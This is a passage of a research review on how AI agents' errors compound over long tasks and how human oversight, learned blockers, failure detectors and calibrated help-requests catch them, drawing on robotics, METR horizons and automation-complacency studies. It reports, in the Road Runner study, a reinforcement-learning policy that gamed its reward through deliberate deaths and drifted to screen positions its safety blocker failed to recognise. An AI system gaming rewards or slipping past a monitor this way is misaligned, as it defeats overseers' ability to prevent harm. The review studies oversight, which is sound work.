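On the software and computer-use runs, the large models were barely better at telling whether a run had failed at all than a judge that called every run a failure. The usual measure, F1, combines the share of failures that a judge catches with the share of the runs it flags that did fail. The best F1 scores were 70% for software and 88% for computer use. Because failures made up 51% of the software runs and 75% of the computer-use runs, calling every run a failure would have scored 68% and 86%.

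They also erred in opposite directions. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of failed software runs, but about two in five of its alarms were false. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32%. If an organisation used these models to decide which runs a person should read, GPT-5.5 would create a lot of unnecessary work and Claude Opus 4.6 would leave most failures unread.

Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to locate the first mistake in a run, using runs with step-by-step labels. They report that it does this more accurately than the large models. When Scout chose among several finished attempts at each task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of computer-use tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a set of software tasks. This shows that a learned checker can improve results when an agent can try the same task several times and discard the failures. Scout made these choices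 after the runs had ended, so the results do not show whether it would stop a destructive command in time.

### Does the failure rate stay constant as tasks get longer?

If every stretch of a task carries the same risk of failure, success should fall exponentially with length, as in the $p^T$ formula. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, has relevant data. It gives agents tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also attempted, and measures task length by how long those people took. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that an agent succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success four times in five.

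Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the failure rate might be constant per minute of human working time. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

This equals 0.8 when $t = h \log_2 1.25 \approx 0.32\,h$, so a constant rate predicts an 80% horizon that is about 32% of the 50% horizon.

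The published figures for METR's original set of tasks do not agree with one another:

| | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Prediction from one constant failure rate | 32% |
| Range in the original study | 17–25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, figures from March 2026 | 36% |

The range comes from Kwa and colleagues, who found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The last row comes from *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which cites METR's horizons of about 55 and 20 minutes. A correction may explain part of the difference. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it fixed a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026. The mistake concerned regularisation, a penalty that tends to flatten a fitted curve and so push the two horizons apart. METR (2026) also notes that the limited choice of tasks, about 230 in the current set,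 often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

#### Why varied difficulty widens the gap

A ratio below 32% between the 80% and 50% horizons does not show that the failure rate changes during a task, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can also produce it. Suppose that half of the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard, and that the failure rate within each task is constant. The agent succeeds half the time on easy tasks that are 100 minutes long and on hard tasks that are 10 minutes long. Across all tasks, it then succeeds on 50% at 26 minutes and on 80% at 6.4 minutes, a ratio of 25%. At 6.4 minutes it already fails 36% of the hard tasks, which lowers the 80% horizon. At 26 minutes it fails most of the hard tasks but still completes 84% of the easy ones, which raises the 50% horizon.

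GPT-5's chance of success varies between METR's tasks, even among those of similar length. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, it would be expected to succeed in all six runs on only 1 task in 64.

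Ord later fitted another kind of curve and concluded that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve fitted across many different tasks cannot support that conclusion. For the type of curve METR fits, any ratio below one quarter is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, depending on the mix of task difficulties. Kwa and colleagues' figures are in or at the edge of that range.

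If an agent fails at a constant rate $\lambda$ on a task of length $t$, it succeeds in one attempt with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$ and in both of two attempts with probability $e^{-2\lambda t}$, which is also its chance of completing a single task twice as long at the same rate. The two probabilities remain equal after averaging over tasks, provided that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. Similarly, the length at which four attempts *all* succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon.

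The actual reduction is smaller. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which requiring four successes shortened the horizon by a factor of 2.33 on METR's original tasks and 2.39 on the newer set. If agents always solved some tasks and never solved the others, the factor would be 1.

A factor between 1 and 4 could mean that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, as error propagation would predict. It could also mean that the time humans take on a task is a poor guide to how hard agents find it, so that success depends mainly on which task an agent gets. Runs that share a technical fault would shift the result in the same direction. In Zhao's analysis, the data for five leading models on the original tasks are evidence against a constant or falling failure rate, given several assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. On the newer tasks, the answer depends on how METR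 obtained the human times. Zhao concludes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths to decide between these explanations.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together, and collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude agents on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Performance fell sharply as tasks got longer, and planning and memory errors made up a growing share of failures. This is better evidence about the effect of length than a comparison of unrelated tasks. But an inserted step can be harder than the steps around it, and a longer task offers more chances to fail, so the drop in performance alone does not measure error propagation.

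### How much of this is distribution shift?

Self-induced shift contributes to error propagation. A model that had answered correctly would not see a history full of wrong totals, and Sinha and colleagues showed that such a history lowers later accuracy. An agent that has deleted a needed package or edited the wrong file similarly faces conditions created by its own error.

The contribution of outside shift is much harder to estimate from annotated runs. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* gives a clear example of such shift, in which somebody renames the columns of a database and the agent keeps writing queries with the old names. Some of these queries fail with an error message, while others run and silently return wrong results. However, the study groups such cases with other environmental failures, including a slow web page and a robot gripper that slips at random. An agent may have met these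 ordinary disturbances many times in training.

Rahman and colleagues classed 6.9% of mistakes as errors about tools or the environment, such as assuming the wrong operating system or software version. Three quarters of these did not result from earlier mistakes. The category as a whole made up about 14% of mistakes in the first third of a run and 3% in the last. An agent might assume the wrong version because its training data came from differently configured machines, which would be an outside shift, or because it did not check.

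Wang and colleagues traced only one of 95 agent failures to a fault in the external environment and seven to the interfaces between agents and tools. This is only weak evidence that outside changes seldom matter, because the agents worked on questions and programming tasks in sandboxes, where little was likely to change.

Estimating the effect requires running the same agent on the same tasks before and after a change to its environment, such as a renamed command or a rearranged web page. Robotics researchers make the same kind of comparison when they move a camera. Editing the agent's history could then separate the effect of the outside change from that of the agent's own earlier mistakes. Suppose that, with an error-free history, an agent gets 99% of steps right in the familiar setting and 96% in the changed one. If its accuracy in the changed setting falls to 90% when its history contains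 its own mistakes, then the outside change accounts for three percentage points of lost accuracy per step, and the earlier mistakes for another six.

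## Experiments in which people correct a system or the system asks for help

A person who stops a wrong action changes the situation the system faces next. Experimenters can therefore test whether people limit error propagation by running the same system with and without a person and counting the failures. Depending on the experiment, the person vetoes dangerous actions, takes the controls, or waits until the system asks for help.

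### Blocking dangerous actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested vetoes on three Atari games in *Trial without Error*. Their system used *reinforcement learning*, in which a policy tries actions and changes according to the rewards. Such a policy normally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. The researchers counted one outcome in each game as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

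In one experiment, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for four to four and a half hours while a system played it. When the system chose an action that would cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe one, and the system received a penalty. The researchers then trained a separate network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's interventions. The Blocker replaced the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

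Without oversight, the system caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced the death rate from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames.

The Blocker had to stay in place. When the researchers penalised catastrophes without blocking them, the system never completely stopped causing them. Even after it had mastered Pong, it attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes. The attempts ended only when the researchers froze the policy and made it deterministic, which suggests that continued training kept making the system forget what it had learned about avoiding catastrophes.

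Road Runner also exposed a weakness in the Blocker. Dying at the right moment sends the player back through the first level, where points are easier to earn, so reinforcement learning favoured deliberate deaths. An early Blocker prevented most of them for 16 million frames. Then the policy began to move along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. This position looked unlike others on the screen, and the Blocker failed to prevent the deaths. The death rate rose almost as high as it was without oversight.

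The system caused this shift itself, because learning rewarded whatever the Blocker failed to recognise. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. The Pong Blocker was more robust and stopped every catastrophe, even when the researchers connected it to a system they had trained to seek catastrophes out.

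#### The cost in human time

Saunders and colleagues estimate the hours of watching needed to train a Blocker as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each dangerous one, and $N$ is the number of dangerous examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives 4.4 hours.

Once the system had learned to avoid catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with a system that safe, they would have needed about 110 days of uninterrupted watching to collect the same 120 examples. Overseeing a safer system in this way therefore takes more of a person's time, since they wait longer for each useful example.

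For a larger game, Montezuma's Revenge, they estimated that human oversight would take at least a year, because a system might need 100 million frames just to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from. They concluded that their method would not scale to more complex environments. They proposed calling the person only when the system approaches unfamiliar or dangerous situations, but this requires never missing a new kind of catastrophe.

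### Taking the controls

A veto is enough when one safe action averts the danger, and Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes of this sort. A car drifting towards the edge of the road may instead need several seconds of steering. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let a person do all of that steering.

Human-gated DAgger removes ordinary DAgger's requirement that the expert supply labels without being in control. The learned policy drives until the expert judges the situation unsafe. The expert then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the steering during these takeovers goes into the training data, so all the new examples are recoveries.

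Kelly and colleagues trained a policy to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. They started with 10,000 labelled moments of human driving and added 2,000 more in each of five rounds, except in the last HG-DAgger round, which produced fewer because the policy no longer got into trouble often enough. They report the number of labels, but not the number of takeovers or the hours of work.

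In the final test on a real car, with simulated obstacles, each policy drove without corrections for about a kilometre. The behaviour-cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that there was too little driving for firm conclusions. A kilometre without a collision is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about three collisions per kilometre. In their simulations, HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily than the alternatives.

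The test shows what the policy learned from the corrections. It does not show what share of dangerous situations the driver caught, because nobody counted the ones the driver missed during training. Liu and colleagues object that human-gated methods are unreliable because people vary widely in when they step in and when they hand back control. Kelly and colleagues themselves rule the method out where a person cannot quickly recognise and react to danger.

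#### Later methods

Robotics researchers still use HG-DAgger. For example, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* used it to collect the corrections on the furniture task. Others have combined human takeovers with reinforcement learning, and *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two such methods. RLIF treats the moment a person takes over as a negative reward, so the system can learn from a takeover even if the correction was clumsy. HIL-SERL stores each correction in both the expert demonstrations and the robot's own experience, and the policy learns from both.

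In most of these systems, an operator still has to watch the robot, decide when to step in and supply the right movement. *UniIntervene++* uses a second learned agent to decide when to intervene, make the correction and return control, and a human can still take over if that agent fails. This should save labour, but the second agent may have the same weakness as the Road Runner Blocker, since it too can meet situations unlike those it learned from.

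### Setting a threshold for asking

A system that asks for help needs a score for its own uncertainty and a threshold above which it asks. One common score is the disagreement among several models trained on the same task. Kelly and colleagues recorded this disagreement whenever the driver took over and set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of the values. In simulation, their trained policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started with disagreement above the threshold as when it started below it. Disagreement was therefore a useful sign of collision risk in this test, but they did not state an error rate for the threshold.

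*Conformal prediction* supplies one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in KnowNo, a method for robots whose plans come from a language model. Suppose somebody tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a confidence.
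2. Beforehand, people have marked the right option in a set of calibration cases. The program looks up how much confidence the model gave to the right option in each.
3. It sets the threshold low enough to keep the right option in the desired share of cases. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest of those confidences.
4. In a new case, the program keeps every option at or above the threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose. (It also asks if none remains.)

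If the threshold is 0.12 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.30 and everything else less than 0.12, the two bowls remain as options and the robot asks for help. This works even if the confidences are inaccurate, but more options then remain and the robot asks more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the success rate stayed at its target, but the share of cases needing help rose from 67% to 86%.

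#### A guarantee for a whole sequence

Calibration is harder for a sequence of decisions, because each action affects the next input, so the cases are no longer independent. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks. They score each calibration task by the lowest confidence that the model gave to a right option at any step, then set one threshold for all steps. With a 90% target, the right option stays in the set at every step in at least 90% of new tasks, on average over calibration sets.

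The guarantee sidesteps error propagation. The calibration sequences assume that every earlier action was right. Once the robot takes a wrong action, the task already counts as a failure, so the calculation leaves out what happens next. It therefore treats a wrong turn that delays the robot by a minute the same as one that gets it hit by a lorry.

In a test, a physical robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences it only partly knew. It completed 38% of tasks without help and 74% with help, close to the target of 75%. Help reduced the number of failed tasks by 58%, but the robot asked for it at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of tasks. Labelling 400 sequences for calibration took about another four hours.

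A second robot, in an office kitchen, chose a suitable plan in 87% of cases but completed the task in only 76%. The guarantee covers the choice of plan, not the grasping and carrying. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly, which Ren and colleagues name as a limitation.

### Alarms during a robot's movement

Vision-language-action models produce a stream of movements without a list of options a person could choose from. For these models, researchers build *failure detectors*, which compute a risk score at every step and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. In SAFE, a widely used design, a small network predicts from the policy's internal activations whether the run will fail. SAFE sets the threshold by conformal prediction on successful runs and varies it over time, because even normal runs get higher risk scores at some moments than at others.

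Calibrating on successful runs limits false alarms, because it shows how high the score goes when nothing is wrong, but it does not limit missed failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reduces false alarms further by requiring two warnings at once, one for an unfamiliar observation and one for uncertain actions. For example, a new tablecloth may set off the first warning without stopping a robot that is moving normally.

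#### Too late, or too often

Warning time is usually the interval between the alarm and the failure, so it depends on when the failure is taken to begin. *FailureSpot* (2026) compares alarms with the marked moment when a run started to go wrong, and also marks the recovery if the robot got back on course by itself. Even an early alarm is of little use if the task can no longer be rescued.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) compared a robot's responses from the same states in simulation, with no people taking part. They saved the complete state of the robot and its surroundings every eight or ten steps, then returned to the saved states and had the robot either carry on or follow a fixed recovery script. In the script, the robot paused, released the object if it had been closing its gripper, and moved its arm away before starting again.

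In one failed run, the last state with at least an even chance of success was at step 48. The run was recorded as a failure when time ran out at step 220. By the usual measure, an alarm at step 100 would have given 120 steps of warning, but it would have come too late to save the run.

Across 66 failed runs of OpenVLA-OFT in altered conditions, only 14 contained any saved state from which carrying on had an even chance of success. Adding the recovery script raised this to 34. In nearly half of the failures, then, neither response would probably have worked at any point. (A skilled person could presumably rescue more than a fixed script can. In some other conditions the script lowered the chance of success.)

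False alarms are costly because they interrupt runs that would have succeeded. Suppose 10% of runs fail, stopping a doomed run early saves one minute, and restarting a good run wastes four. Even a detector that catches every failure at once loses time overall if it stops more than

$$\frac{0.10}{0.90} \times \frac{1}{4} \approx 2.8\%$$

of the good runs. With the costs that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assumed, the limit for such an ideal detector was between 2.0% and 3.3%. Designers commonly tune detectors to a rate of 5%. The usual measures of accuracy and timing approved real detectors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but in none of 15 did a detector qualify as better than never intervening.

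This calculation counts only time. The simulated failures were all timeouts, and none broke anything. If each failure in the example also did damage worth ten minutes, a detector that caught every failure could wrongly stop about 31% of good runs before it became a net loss. The result is therefore a reason to doubt alarms that only save time, and has less bearing on alarms that prevent injuries.

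### What happens to confidence under shift

A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the decisions it makes with 80% confidence. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether calibration holds under distribution shift. They trained image classifiers on undistorted images, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased, whichever method they used.

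*Temperature scaling*, a popular way to correct a model's confidence, adjusts all of its confidences by a single factor chosen on familiar data. It worked well on familiar pictures and much less well on heavily distorted ones. On a quarter of the distorted versions of one set of small images, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was at least 18 percentage points. The equivalent gap was at least 29 points for an unadjusted classifier and 11 for an *ensemble*, which averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. Ensembles did best on most tests, and five networks gave most of the benefit, but they multiply the amount of computation needed.

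Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from 10 classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right. If such a system had asked for help only when its confidence was below 90%, more than a third of the answers it gave without asking would have been wrong.

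Conformal prediction is also vulnerable to distribution shift, because its guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Suppose engineers calibrate KnowNo for a 10% failure rate in tidy kitchens and then send the robot to cluttered ones. If the model now gives the right option too little confidence in 30% of tasks, the failure rate rises to 30%, and nothing in the procedure reveals this. The inequality for outside shift also applies here. If the total variation distance between the old and new joint distributions of cases and right answers is 0.05, a failure rate of 10% can rise to at most 15%. But nobody can measure that distance before collecting data from the new kitchens.

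#### Recalibrating on altered cases

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make SAFE work better under changed conditions. They added distracting objects to the scene, reworded the instructions and ran the robot policy again, then used these runs both to train the detector and to set its threshold. The table shows F1 scores for detecting failed runs, averaged over nine threshold settings.

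| Robot policy | Flag every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated $\pi_0$ | 53% | 71% | 75% |
| Simulated OpenVLA | 83% | 86% | 87% |
| Real $\pi_0$ | 73% | 41% | 54% |
| Real $\pi_0$-FAST | 77% | 75% | 81% |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE every time. On the real arm running $\pi_0$, which faced new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting, both detectors still scored below a rule that calls every run a failure. That rule would be useless in practice because it would also stop every successful run. The scores are averages over nine settings, so they don't show the best setting's result, but a score of 54% still means that the detector missed many failures, raised many false alarms, or both.

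Rajaprakash and colleagues also found that a detector trained on altered simulated runs and calibrated on real ones beat a detector trained only on real runs, which cost more to collect. This approach depends on guessing roughly which changes will occur, because a detector prepared for clutter and rewording is not specifically prepared for a slipping gripper.

A person who receives an alarm also needs to know what is going wrong. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested whether a detector could identify the type of failure on a real robot. The detector was right 54.3% of the time in seen settings and 21.7% in unseen ones, where guessing would have scored 20%. In a setting new to the detector, the operator would have to diagnose the failure without its help.

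### Advantages the person had

Human overseers in these experiments had an easier task than they would often have in real use. In the game study, two of the researchers were the overseers, so they knew exactly which outcomes to prevent. In Pong, at 0.8 seconds per observation, a dangerous action came up about every two minutes. At the same pace, someone overseeing the more careful system in the labour estimate would have waited about 22 hours for each dangerous action.

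In the test car, one driver supervised only that vehicle, and a second driver sat ready to prevent a real accident. The obstacles were stationary and about 30 metres apart. In some of the simulated tests, the car started at 4 to 5 metres per second, a speed at which it would take at least six seconds to get from one obstacle to the next. At motorway speed, it would take about one second.

KnowNo's robot could safely wait for an answer, and the simulated user always knew which food belonged where. One person might serve several such robots if each question took a few seconds, but a robot that asks at more than half of its steps needs someone almost constantly. A vehicle that asked for help this way in traffic would need an answer before the next car arrived.

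## Laboratory studies of people monitoring and checking automation

The overseers in the robot and video-game experiments usually had one machine to watch and knew which dangers to look for. Psychologists have tested people in harder conditions, giving them other work to do and a machine that is usually right. The researchers often plant the machine's errors themselves, so they can measure directly what fraction people catch, at least for the kinds of error they planted.

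### Watching a machine that usually works

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a simple flight simulator on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. In the main task, people steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, some of which it missed and people were supposed to catch. The routine's reliability stayed either low or high for one group, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for another. After about 20 minutes, the group with constant reliability was much worse than the other at noticing the routine's failures. The researchers called this *complacency*.

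Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, give more detail on an experiment of this design with 24 participants. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, in which the pointer on one of four gauges drifted out of its usual range. At high reliability, the routine corrected 14 of them and left two for the person. At low reliability, it corrected nine and left seven. People whose routine varied were catching more than 80% of its misses after the fourth block. The catch rate of the others stayed low, and it made no significant difference whether their routine was the better or the worse one. (The subgroups were small, so a modest difference could have escaped notice.)

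More reliable automation can therefore lead to more missed malfunctions overall. Suppose a routine with constant reliability handles 87.5% of malfunctions and the person catches 30% of the rest, so 8.8% get past both. If a routine with varying reliability handles only 72% on average but the person catches 80% of the rest, 5.6% get past both. The 30% is an illustration, but in the experiment, too, person and machine together did better when reliability varied.

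For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the routine off, the closest this experiment came to an outside shift. People who were used to constant reliability caught more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the other group, because their earlier habits persisted.

#### Why people stop looking

Competition for attention seems to be the main cause of complacency. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whatever the automation's reliability. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) likewise concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

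The word "complacency" is a little unfair to the people in the 1992 experiment. The researchers told them that the automated routine was imperfect and that they had to supervise it, but also told them to focus on steering and fuel. When two tasks need constant input and a third mostly runs without help, it may be quite sensible to neglect the third. The neglect becomes a problem when the automation gets worse and the person does not adjust.

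Not every experiment finds the effect. In an earlier simulation of air-traffic control, researchers gave people a computer aid that occasionally failed to flag a possible conflict between aircraft. They predicted that these people would detect the unflagged conflicts less efficiently than people without the aid, but the results did not support this.

#### Handing the task back from time to time

Returning an automated task to the person at intervals is a more practical way to keep them alert than making the machine unreliable. In another experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues alternated ten minutes of manual work with ten minutes in which software handled one of the three tasks. People did better at some of their remaining tasks while the software was helping, although the benefit shrank with practice. They showed no lasting loss of performance when they took the automated task back.

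They did less well at supervising the automated periods. The experimenters had programmed the software to make occasional small deviations, such as letting the steering target drift. People reported noticing 50% of these deviations in steering, 40% on the gauges and 25% in fuel management. They reported only after the block had ended, so some may have noticed a deviation and forgotten it.

*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* describes an experiment in which people got immediate feedback on their performance with an automated aid whose reliability changed over time. Their performance rose and fell with the aid's reliability, but their trust did not. Trust depended on the aid's initial reliability and declined in both groups. Trust ratings are an imperfect guide to how carefully people check, but the result is a reason to doubt that seeing their own scores is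 enough to make people notice a shift.

### More automation and harder recoveries

Machines can take over the stages of a job in which someone gathers information, analyses it, chooses an action or carries the action out. A *meta-analysis*, which combines the results of many studies statistically, used 18 experiments to test how people's performance changes as machines take over more of these stages. It measured the relationship with a rank correlation, which is $+1$ if more automation always goes with better performance and $-1$ if it always goes with worse.

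While the automation worked properly, the average correlation between the degree of automation and the joint performance of people and machines was $+0.51$. After the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand, the correlation was $-0.34$, so people tended to do worse if they had previously had more automation. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further.

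The trade-off was sharpest in the six experiments that compared machines that only supplied or analysed information with machines that also helped to choose the action. In these experiments, the correlations were $+0.68$ in routine work and $-0.90$ after a breakdown. The second correlation rests on very few experiments, because only some of the six measured performance after a breakdown. But it is plausible that having to choose each action keeps people aware of the situation, and that they may lose track of it when they watch a machine choose.

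An autonomous system chooses its own actions by definition, so its overseer has no part in the choice, which makes recovery harder. Involving the overseer in choosing would help most with recovery, but it would give up much of the benefit of autonomy.

The meta-analysis records only whether each experiment found a significant difference and in which direction, not how much worse people performed, so a half-second delay and a crash could count the same. Most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning question how well such findings apply to complex workplaces, and doubt more generally that anyone can use experimental data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. This strong position would rule out a good deal of useful engineering, but it is still a fair warning against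 using $-0.34$ to predict performance in a power station.

### How many seconds a takeover needs

A person who notices a problem must also act in time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, almost all in driving simulators. Across 520 experimental conditions, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or the start of a hazardous event. A car at 120 km/h covers about 90 metres in that time.

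Averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest drivers had a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. The table shows the average effect of changing one thing within a study.

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time allowance instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert | +1.19 s |
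| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s |
| A warning instead of none | −0.58 s |
| A second takeover instead of a first | −1.00 s |
| A warning by sound instead of by sight only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of the time allowance shows that takeover time partly measures how long people choose to take, so the average of 2.72 seconds is not the fastest drivers can manage.

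Practice and audible warnings both seem to help. However, studies measured the gain from practice at a second takeover in the same experiment, often within the same drive. A driver whose car last needed help four months ago will probably perform more like drivers did in their first takeover than in their second.

These studies may also understate how much a warning would help with a silent error. When drivers got no warning, an event in their surroundings, such as a stationary vehicle ahead, prompted them to act, and the researchers measured response time from that event. If a car misreads a sign and continues smoothly down the wrong road, there may be no such event for some time.

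#### Slow drivers and bad takeovers

Average takeover times hide the drivers who matter most for safety. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times, and that individual drivers may take much longer than the averages suggest. The participants also knew they were in an experiment.

This spread can greatly affect the catch rate. Suppose every driver notices the warning, and takeover times have a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses (a log-normal distribution). If drivers have five seconds before a collision, about 5% will act too late. Holding a phone raises the mean by 1.33 seconds, to about four seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread grows along with the mean. If it grows in proportion, about 24% will act too late,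 nearly five times as many.

A driver who has touched the brake may not yet have control of the car. According to one earlier review cited by Zhang and colleagues, a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds to take over successfully. According to another, ten seconds is adequate. Both figures are well above the average takeover time. A later review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, found that faster takeovers were associated with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. Haste may not have caused the crashes, since a dangerous situation can require a response that is both fast and violent, but a short takeover time is not enough to show that a takeover went well.

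The two reviews disagree about how urgency and traffic affect takeover times. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster in urgent situations and somewhat more slowly in traffic. In the later review, takeover times were about 37% longer for urgent requests and shorter in heavier traffic. Comparisons across studies can easily mislead, because experiments with urgent hazards differ from the others in many respects. The effects of phones and practice deserve more confidence than either review's finding on urgency, because researchers measured them by changing one thing at a time.

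### Checking a machine's advice

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they mostly predate today's language models.

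The measure they used, Hedges' $g$, is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On a test where that standard deviation is 10 percentage points, $g = -0.23$ means an average score 2.3 points lower.

| Combination compared with | Hedges' $g$ |
|---|---|
| The better of person and AI, all experiments | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 |
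| The better of the two, where the person was stronger | +0.46 |
| The person alone, all experiments | +0.64 |

People with AI therefore did better than people without it, but on average worse than whichever was stronger alone, the person or the AI. Results varied widely between experiments. The losses came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive, at $+0.19$, but not distinguishable from zero.

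The rows that separate strong machines from weak ones matter most for oversight. People who checked a machine weaker than themselves improved on its results, but those who checked a stronger one usually made its results worse, because they overruled it in the wrong places.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment with two tasks that used the same interface and a machine that was right 73% of the time. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the machine, which was better than either alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the machine, which was worse than the machine alone.

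In the bird task, the machine was wrong on 27% of the images and the combination of person and machine on 10%. People must therefore have corrected at least 17 of every 27 machine errors (63%), and more if they also overruled any correct answers. In the hotel task, the combination was wrong 31% of the time. If people corrected a third of the machine's errors, they must also have changed about 18% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

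There are reasons to be cautious about concluding that review is pointless for strong machines. The "better of the two" is a demanding standard because an organisation may not know in advance which is better, and picking the higher measured score afterwards slightly favours whichever was lucky. The experiments also mostly measured average accuracy or quality, which cannot show whether a reviewer stopped the most harmful errors.

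Dividing the work differently might avoid the losses. In three of the experiments, the researchers decided beforehand which parts of the task the person would do and which the machine would do. The average effect in these three was $+0.22$, but with so few experiments the true effect could be anything from a substantial loss to a large gain.

### When the machine is misleading

These results are only limited evidence that people will improve on a machine when distribution shift makes it worse than they are. The comparison was between tasks, and people may know that they are good at identifying birds. Under a shift, the machine gets worse on particular cases in a task where it has usually been right, and the person has to recognise which cases those are.

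In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe an experiment in which they had 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each review ten historical intensive care cases and rate their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant high ratings for patients who had an emergency and low ratings for those who did not. Participants worked without AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with notes highlighting relevant data in the patient's record, or with both.

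Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of more than 100% presumably means that they were more worried about safe patients than about those in danger, which fits the researchers' statement that participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

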